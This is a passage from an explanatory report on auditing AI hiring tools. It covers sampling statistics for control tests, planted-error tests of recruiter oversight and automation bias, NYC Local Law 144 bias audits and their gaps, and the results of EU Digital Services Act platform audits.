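The standards do not rank all five. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023), the Irish text of ISA 500, gives rules of thumb, all with important exceptions: written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, evidence from independent outsiders is more reliable than internal evidence, and what auditors see for themselves is more reliable than what they hear about. Both standards are firmer about inquiry, which is not enough on its own to show that a control operated effectively.

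The four-second reviews show why. Recruiters will probably tell the auditor that they read every CV, and a recruiter with the auditor sitting beside them will probably take three minutes over each file. The auditor needs the log to see what happens on other days.

IAASA also lists recalculation and "analytical procedures", which compare figures that should be consistent with each other. If the employer's timesheets show 200 hours of reviewing instead of the expected 1,800, the auditor knows something is wrong before opening any files.

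The starting point of a test matters too. To find debts a company has left out of its accounts, an auditor should look at unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, because the list of recorded debts cannot contain the missing ones. For the same reason, the search for unreviewed rejections starts from the mail server, not the log.

### How much a sample can prove

Suppose the auditor draws 25 of the year's 36,000 rejection letters at random and finds an earlier decision for each. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If a share *p* of all letters went out without a decision, the chance that one randomly chosen letter has a decision is 1 − p, and the chance that all *n* letters have one is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

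(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor checks 25 letters and finds no failures, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 11.3%. But 11.3% of 36,000 letters is more than 4,000. To get the bound under 5%, the auditor needs to check at least 59 letters and find no failures.

| Letters drawn at random | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
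|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.8% |
| 93 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The last column is calculated the same way, but from the chance of finding at most one failure. A single failure in 59 letters raises the bound from just under 5% to 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and keep the bound under 5% has to draw 93 letters from the start.

Drawing 34 more letters only after a failure in the first 59 gives the control a second chance, so it is not equivalent to drawing all 93 at the start. A control that fails 5% of the time would then pass in about 7.5% of audits instead of 5%. The auditor should therefore set the sample size and the number of permitted failures in advance.

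The AUASB accepts that some deviations from a control will happen, for instance because of staff changes, seasonal peaks or human error, but the auditor must investigate them and decide whether the control is still reliable. An error routine that sends letters to everyone with a scanned CV is a much bigger problem than a recruiter who closed one file by mistake, even if only one such letter turned up in the sample.

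Small samples can easily miss a fault of that kind. In the earlier example, 800 of the 36,000 letters bypassed the review. A random sample of 25 letters would contain none of the 800 in 57% of audits, and a sample of 59 would contain none in 27%.

The formula works only if every letter has the same chance of selection. If recruiters skipped half of all reviews and the employer chooses which 25 files the auditor sees, it can pick them all from the 18,000 files with completed reviews and guarantee a clean result. The auditor cannot calculate any bound from that sample and learns only that those 25 reviews took place.

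Even an honest employer will tend to leave out cases in which the software failed if it sends the files that are easiest to retrieve. Similarly, a random sample from June supports a figure for June but not for the year.

### When to test every case

An auditor with the right data often does not need a sample. The AUASB notes that auditors can use software to test an entire population. A short program could compare all 36,000 letters with the log and find all 800 unreviewed rejections. The result would have no sampling error, but it would still depend on complete and accurate data.

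A program can only check what the data contain. It can establish that a decision came before a letter, but someone has to read the CV to judge whether "too little experience" was a fair reason for rejecting an applicant. A sensible audit uses a program to check the times and order of all decisions, and a person to review the quality of a random sample.

How often a control runs also affects how it is tested. The lock that blocks any letter that lacks a decision runs continuously and automatically. Because software applies a fixed rule consistently, the AUASB considers it reasonable to test such a control once and then check that nobody has changed the program or its settings. This reasoning does not apply to the ranking if it depends on a language model, because the model's outputs can vary.

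The employer's comparison of rejection rates runs monthly, so it produces twelve reports a year. If staff skipped one month, an auditor who checks two months at random has an 83% chance of missing the gap. Reading all twelve is easy and removes the problem. Some controls, such as stopping the whole system in an emergency, almost never run. The auditor can watch a drill, but if no real event has ever triggered the control, there is no operating record to test.

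Test results also go out of date. The AUASB lets auditors rely on earlier results for an unchanged control if they retest it at least every third audit, but requires them to test controls over significant risks in the current period. Auditors should retest sooner if a control depends heavily on people or if the staff have changed. By these rules, an auditor should test the recruiters' review every year. The auditor should also make some of these tests unannounced.

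The rules may change. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which covers ISA 330 and ISA 500, is open for comment until 15 December 2026. The IAASB says the drafts would broaden the scope of tests of controls. It aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

### The four-second review

The median review took four seconds, so at least 18,000 of the 36,000 reviews took four seconds or less. Nobody can read a two-page CV in that time, but the auditor should rule out innocent explanations first. A hospital can reject a nursing applicant at a glance if they have no nursing registration. Recruiters may have read a batch of CVs on paper and entered the decisions together afterwards. The timer may start only when the decision box opens.

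The auditor can separate the jobs with such a strict requirement from the others, and check the log's times with a stopwatch during a few reviews. If the median is still four seconds for jobs that call for judgement, the recruiters are not reviewing most applications. Long review times are much weaker evidence that they are, since recruiters can leave files open without reading them.

Override rates are hard to interpret. If recruiters overturned only 36 of 36,000 proposed rejections, they may be inattentive, or the tool may be accurate.

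A high override rate is not necessarily better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests, where hires tended to turn out worse when managers made more exceptions to the test results. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, cites widely varying rates. Judges in one trial followed an algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, while participants in a laboratory study changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. None of these rates measures how many of the overrides were correct.

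To judge the 36 overrides, the auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Two experienced recruiters could separately re-read 200 randomly chosen proposals without seeing the score or the original decision. Suppose both would have interviewed 10 of these applicants. That is 5%, or 1,800 proposals a year. Even at the low end of the statistical range, about 2.7%, recruiters should have overturned nearly 1,000, so 36 overrides would suggest inattention.

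If users record a provisional decision before the software shows them the score, the auditor can also measure how often the score changes their decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment with the same design, in which workers classified images and saw the AI's recommendation only after making an initial choice.

The auditor can make the same comparison with the employer's log. If recruiters provisionally chose to interview 900 applicants and reversed 864 of those decisions after seeing a low score, the tool is in effect making the decisions. Some reversals may be justified, so the auditor should have someone re-read a random sample of the 864 applications without seeing the scores.

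### How to run a planted-error test

Planted errors avoid much of this uncertainty. In the earlier test, 50 strong applications had wrongly low scores, and recruiters could reject at most five of them. The queue must also contain weak applications that the tool was right to reject, because a recruiter who overturns every proposed rejection would catch all 50 errors. The results below are invented.

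| Recruiter | Planted errors caught, of 50 | Correct rejections overturned, of 200 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 12 | Reads the CVs and can tell the two groups apart |
| B | 3 | 2 | Follows the tool |
| C | 45 | 178 | Overturns almost everything |

On planted errors alone, C would pass.

The choice of errors also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors, but the employer should include omissions in its own test. For example, it could plant applications in which the tool failed to read the applicant's most recent job. Litvak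 did not count false alarms, so the benchmark could not distinguish a system like recruiter A from one like recruiter C.

Recruiters should take the test at their normal pace. If they have a free afternoon to review 20 files, the test will measure their ability rather than their usual practice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how the amount of checking affects the number of errors caught, again with an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked financial drafts that each contained at most one wrong figure, and could look up original figures one line at a time. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine.

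The share of planted errors can distort the result too. In the table above, 20% of the tool's proposals are wrong, compared with about 5% in real use. Recruiters who notice this will probably check more carefully than usual. In *Counting the Bandages*, almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch between the two came close to the point where checking became worthwhile. A more realistic test with 50 errors among 1,000 files would take 50 hours at three minutes per file, or five hours for each of ten recruiters. An employer that cannot spare the time can run the shorter test, but should treat a good result with more caution.

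If recruiters miss most of the errors, the employer needs to know why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The auditor can give the same recruiters the original CVs and unlimited time. If they then find the errors, they have the skill, and the problem is the workload or what the screen shows them.

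Incentives can also undermine a well-designed review. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where staff have throughput targets, overriding the system must not harm their careers. An auditor should therefore read the recruiters' bonus rules, because pay that depends on the number of files closed rewards four-second reviews.

### What experiments on human oversight have found

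People often follow a flawed AI system's recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which participants who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Participants without AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

The problem also occurs outside hiring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI. This is a share of the errors, so it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether the AI helped them overall.

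A large study of working recruiters had a more encouraging result. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the software recommended a list of candidates, which recruiters could assess before searching the CV database themselves, or skip. The lists that recruiters produced on their own were fairer in terms of gender than the AI's recommendations, and the combination of the two was fairest.

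Recruiters at Jobindex chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how difficult a job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Kaya also works for the company. The study measured gender balance and did not test whether recruiters noticed individual mistakes. The Jobindex recruiters were looking for good candidates to contact, with names, photos and gender hidden, while the recruiters in the CV example approve rejections that the tool has proposed. An employer can't cite the Jobindex result as evidence that its own review works.

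Better AI can make oversight worse. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, with a higher-quality one, performed worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua called this effect "falling asleep at the wheel". An employer should therefore repeat the planted-error test after a major upgrade, even if the new version is more accurate.

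Because the results depend heavily on the task and the screen, the employer should run its own experiment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with or without reasons linked to evidence in the CV. It suggests measuring decision times, corrections and error severity, and checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants.

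The employer could randomly assign its recruiters to these conditions and give them all the same test queue. Suppose recruiters who cannot see the score pick out 44 of the 50 strong applications, while those who see it first pick out only 6. The employer would then know that its recruiters can recognise a good CV, but that seeing the score first stops them from doing so. Hiding the score until recruiters have made a provisional decision would probably help more than further training.

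## Testing the system's outputs

Even attentive recruiters miss some of the CV tool's mistakes, and recruiters who follow the score let nearly all of them affect applicants. An auditor therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes the tool makes, how often it makes them and whom they harm.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

According to the vendor's technical file, the tool agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters on 91% of 2,000 test applications, above the vendor's minimum of 88%. Suppose the panel would have interviewed 200 of those applicants. A program that rejected everyone would agree with the panel on the other 1,800, or 90%, and would pass the vendor's test.

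The auditor should ask for two error rates, the share of strong applicants the tool rejects and the share of weak applicants it accepts. The following hypothetical example shows one way to arrive at 91%.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong applicants, according to the panel | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Strong applicants the tool rejected | 60 | 30 | 90 |
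| Weak applicants the tool let through | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Applicants the tool let through | 70 (7%) | 130 (13%) | 200 (10%) |

The tool is equally accurate for women and men, but it rejects 60% of strong female applicants and only 30% of strong male applicants. When it misjudges women, it mostly rejects strong applicants, whereas most of its mistakes about men give weak applicants an interview.

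The last row gives a simpler comparison, in which women get through at 7/13, or 0.54, of the rate for men. An auditor can calculate this ratio from real applications without convening a panel to judge which applicants are strong. But the ratio doesn't measure how well the tool picks applicants, since a tool that picked them by lottery would also score close to 1.

### Robustness and repeated runs

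To test robustness, an auditor changes something that should not matter and runs the application through the system again. The auditor might save the CV in another file format, move the education section, add a few typing errors or change the applicant's name. Counting changed decisions is more useful than averaging changes in score. With a cut-off of 55, an applicant whose score falls from 70 to 60 still gets an interview, but one whose score falls from 56 to 54 does not.

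If the ranking depends on a language model, scores may also vary between runs on the same CVs, so the auditor has to measure that variation first. Suppose 60 of 2,000 decisions differ between two identical runs, and 80 differ when the auditor replaces men's names with women's names. The auditor also has to check which way the decisions changed, because a small increase in the total can hide an effect of the name. Random variation should help about as many applicants as it harms, so if 65 of the 80 changes went against the woman's name, the tool is probably reacting to it.

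The system normally scores a real applicant's CV only once. A CV that scores 57, 53, 56, 52 and 58 in five runs gets through three times and fails twice, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. The auditor should run each test CV several times and report how many got through in some runs but not others.

### What access each test needs

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
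|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Dates, missing groups and arithmetic | Whether the underlying data are real |
| Queries alone ("black-box" access) | Accuracy on the auditor's own test CVs, robustness, variation between runs | How real applicants fared |
| The employer's records, including applicants' sex and ethnicity | Differences between groups at the cut-off the employer really uses | Why the tool produces those differences |
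| The model and its training data ("white-box" access) | Each component separately, and whether test CVs were also in the training data | How recruiters use the score |

These kinds of access are not interchangeable. Calculating how many women the employer rejected requires only the applicant records and a spreadsheet, so an auditor with the records could do it without running the tool, but an engineer with the complete model and no records could not do it.

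*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future laws consider giving auditors broader access. One option is to let auditors run any test they like through an interface that hides the model's parameters. A vendor worried about trade secrets could offer this voluntarily. Under the AI Act, even a notified body can examine the model itself only as a last resort.

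### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

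DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that a vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens. Auditors may not work for or have a financial interest in either company, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They don't need a licence or approval from the city.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

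impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. US employers often check this ratio against the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference. Suppose 515 of the 1,000 men and 485 of the 1,000 women in the earlier example scored above the median. The employer could publish the resulting ratio of 0.94, even though the ratio is 0.54 among the top 200 scorers, the only ones the tool lets through. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of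 scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

### The same ratio from 20 applicants and from 2,000

A ratio of 0.75 can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the number of applicants. The last column is calculated for a tool that selects 20% of both groups in the long run.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | Range for the true ratio (95% confidence) | Chance that an even-handed tool gives a ratio below 0.8 |
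|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 to 2.9 | 71% |
| 200 | 40 and 30 | 0.75 | 0.49 to 1.15 | about 26% |
| 2,000 | 400 and 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.86 | under 0.1% |

With 20 applicants per group, one more successful woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1. An even-handed tool's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in most audits of that size. If the ratio is 0.75 with 2,000 applicants per group, the auditor can be confident that a difference exists, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

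New York City's DCWP sets no requirement for statistical significance and leaves auditors to decide how to handle small groups. It lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this is a poor substitute because it depends on the group's share of the data rather than its size. An auditor may omit a group of 790 people from a pool of 40,000, even though that is enough for a useful estimate, but must report a ratio for a group of 20 in a pool of 500.

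### Why a ratio is not a finding of compliance

DCWP tells employers that Local Law 144 requires no specific action if an audit seems to show that a tool disadvantages a group. Discrimination law applies separately, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination complaints. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can therefore comply with Local Law 144 and still lose a discrimination case.

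A tool with a high ratio can still discriminate, because the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejects every applicant over 60 could have a ratio of 1 for every group in the report. A low ratio may have a lawful explanation, such as a required professional licence that fewer people in one group hold. Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

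Companies have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from these audits. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

### How employers avoid the duty

In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

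These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or hidden their reports in an obscure part of the website. An employer may also have decided that its tool was not covered, and an outsider has no way to check. The researchers could count the employers that had complied but could not tell which of the others had failed to, a situation they called "null compliance."

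The definition of a covered tool makes such decisions easy, because a tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

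Suppose the employer with the CV tool recruits for an office in New York. It could argue that the law does not apply because recruiters read every rejected CV and give experience more weight than the score. But its log shows that recruiters reversed 864 of their 900 provisional decisions to interview after seeing a low score, which looks very much like using the output to overrule human judgement. The employer holds the log, and no outsider sees it unless an official asks. This argument would be harder to make under the AI Act as the European Commission reads it, because the Commission treats a similar tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override the scores.

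Employers also have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. A missing report may therefore sometimes mean that the law led an employer to avoid the tools.

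### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, all from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of ratios in an earlier set of 13 reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish,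 so neither the 53% nor the 96% figure describes hiring tools in general.

The city normally requires data from real use, but allows test data when there are too few real cases, and it sets no requirements for how auditors create test data. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data and another 9% did not make clear which kind they used. In one case the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit contained no information about the tool. Another test set produced identical selection rates for every group.

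**Pooled data.** An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose a pool has 50,000 men and 50,000 women, with selection rates of 10% and 9.5%, a ratio of 0.95. One employer in the pool had 1,000 applicants of each sex and selected 10% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. That employer may publish the pooled ratio of 0.95 as its own audit result. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its report, and they found identical results in several companies' reports on the same vendor's tools.

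**Missing demographic data.** Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. DCWP does not let auditors guess it from names or other data. This keeps unreliable guesses out of the audit, but the gaps can change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the gaps could make. If the tool selected *S* of the *N* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's selection rate must lie within these limits:

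S/(N + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x)/(N + x)

Suppose a tool selected 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.90. Another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall from 18% to 13.8%, and the ratio to 0.69. If it selected them all, the women's rate would rise to 36.9%, far above the men's 20%.

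Both cases are extreme. Under the same assumptions, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check this way could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many applicants with missing data the tool selected. The law does not require them to publish this number.

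The reports also had simpler faults. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the most-selected group is the point of comparison, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

### One problem or seventeen

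In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

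Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. The violations are "potential" because nobody has ruled on them. A single company may account for several of them. All 32 companies in the comparison had published an audit, so it does not cover employers that published none.

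DCWP had mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two in the period (Hoodline, 2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Many applicants would not call at all, because they cannot find out that software put them below the cut-off or that the employer should have published an audit.

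DCWP had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, so employers that publish nothing remain the least likely to be questioned.

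### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, around the start of 2026, along with more money and authorisation for a record 561 staff. In May he gave the city council a long list of enforcement actions, from delivery apps to fast-food restaurants, but none were under Local Law 144 (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*).

That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm to its clients, names algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The agency also has a new research and analytics division, which could help it find employers that use such tools without publishing an audit. A bill before the city council would create a separate office to handle complaints about AI.

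### Is a narrow test still worth having?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that officials can check compliance without much expertise. Someone with a calculator can see that a report is two years old, that a group is missing or that a ratio exceeds 1. Two officials will also calculate the same ratio from the same figures, whereas legally trained reviewers often disagree about the AI Act's broader requirements. The Comptroller's findings partly support this defence, because outsiders could identify potential violations in the published reports once they looked properly.

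Levine has argued for "clear, enforceable rules" rather than more disclosure, though mainly in reference to prices and wages (Levine (2026), in *Remarks as Prepared*). Local Law 144 meets only half of that standard. It prescribes a clear calculation, but no result violates the law, and employers have wide discretion over whether they need to do the calculation.

The obvious repair is to add a minimum ratio, together with a required sample size and a rule, fixed in advance, for which data count. With a minimum of 0.8, an even-handed tool would usually fail if it were tested on 20 applicants per group. A minimum would also give employers a stronger reason to try several time periods or data sets and publish the most flattering result.

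Changing who has to report may matter more. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place, which would make missing renewals easy to spot. To stop employers from exempting themselves, the law could also cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, even if the employer says it gives the result little weight.

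Even without a better law, the employer with the CV tool can use its own records to calculate the ratio at the real cut-off of 55, for both the tool's proposals and the recruiters' final decisions. If the ratio rises from 0.54 to 0.85, the recruiters are correcting much of the difference, but if it doesn't change, their review is not narrowing the gap.

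## How far independent audit opinions can be relied on

Unlike the employer, which holds the records, a rejected applicant or another company considering buying the CV tool cannot calculate its error rates and ratios. They may have only an independent auditor's opinion that the tool complies, so they need to know how much work auditors usually do before giving one.

The largest public record of mandatory audits that touch on algorithms comes from online platforms. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal and harmful content online, requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Several of the audited duties concern recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees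 by ranking them, much as the CV tool ranks applicants.

### What each opinion means

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, and base them on sufficient and appropriate evidence. They give a separate conclusion for each duty.

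| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The auditor is confident that the platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The auditor is confident that the platform complied, but criticises its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion |
| Negative | The auditor is confident that the platform did not comply |
| No conclusion, or "disclaimer of opinion" | The auditor could not reach reasonable assurance either way, and must explain why |

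A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is not very informative. Suppose a platform has 75 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.94^75, or about 1%. A platform that failed one duty gets the same overall result as one that failed twenty, so the individual conclusions are more useful to a reader.

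For each duty, the auditor also needs audit criteria, the specific standards for judging compliance. The platform must hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself, and the auditor bases the criteria on these. For example, platforms must handle users' complaints in a timely manner, and Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. If an auditor found that Facebook met this limit but thought 24 hours would be more reasonable, a recital to the audit rules recommends an opinion of "positive with comments". A reader who sees only "positive" would miss the auditor's disagreement with the 72-hour limit.

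Under the rules, auditors must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse whether it complied with each duty. They have to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary. These tests can include reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or trying to trick the system.

If auditors use samples, the platform may not interfere with the selection, and the auditors must justify the sample's size and method in their report. The population they sample from also matters. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between samples of posts taken before and after a platform's moderation. Posts sampled after moderation show what users see but exclude everything the platform has removed. An auditor who samples only these posts can find illegal content that moderators missed, but not lawful content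 that they wrongly deleted.

### Results from the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round, and it benefits if companies appear to improve under audit.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
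| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Some of the improvement is probably real. Negative conclusions on platforms' duty to tell users why they have restricted their content fell from 26% to 5%. Over the same period, negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to notify people who report illegal content of the platform's decision, so auditors did not become more lenient across the board.

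However, the yearly percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, as the three shares add up to 100% in both years. This can make results look better when nothing has improved. Suppose an auditor gives 72 positive conclusions, 17 with comments and 11 negative ones. A year later, the auditor declines to conclude on five of the duties the platform had failed, and everything else stays the same. The share of positive conclusions rises from 72% to 76% (72 out of 95), and the share of negative ones falls from 11% to 6%. Auditors also declined to reach some conclusions in the first round, so it is unclear how much of the reported change this explains.

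The group of audited services also changed. Four platforms had their first audit in 2025, and X replaced an auditor that had reached negative conclusions with one that reached none. Figures for single services need care as well. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 and had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

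Auditors find it easier to approve compliance with narrow duties than with broad ones. In 2025, 87% of services received a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments. On identifying and assessing risks, only 32% received a positive conclusion, while 45% received comments and 18% received no conclusion.

### The reports of late 2026

It is too early for a similar count of the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) states that some reports were still unpublished on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir helped build a public, searchable library of the reports, but it finds only exact words and can misread tables.

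Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore maintain a critical view, but the first negative conclusion did not change the company's position. The guidelines should make it harder for other auditors to accept whatever definition of child safety a platform proposes.

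The audits are also expanding. The third round adds the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, the first audited period starts four months after designation and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report is due around the end of 2027.

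### Admitted limits and unsupported claims

Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors justified their conclusions in four first-round reports. EY, another of the largest accounting firms, had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers chose three provisions that require technical checks:

- users must have control over recommendations, including an option that does not rely on profiling
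- platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling
- advertisers must not target people through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions

This gave them 12 combinations of platform and provision. For each one they recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion.

KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, writing that it could not obtain enough evidence that the platform's recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the audit period. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion and wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but it didn't report an accuracy figure or a method. For Facebook, EY accepted users' self-reported ages as sufficient evidence of who was a minor.

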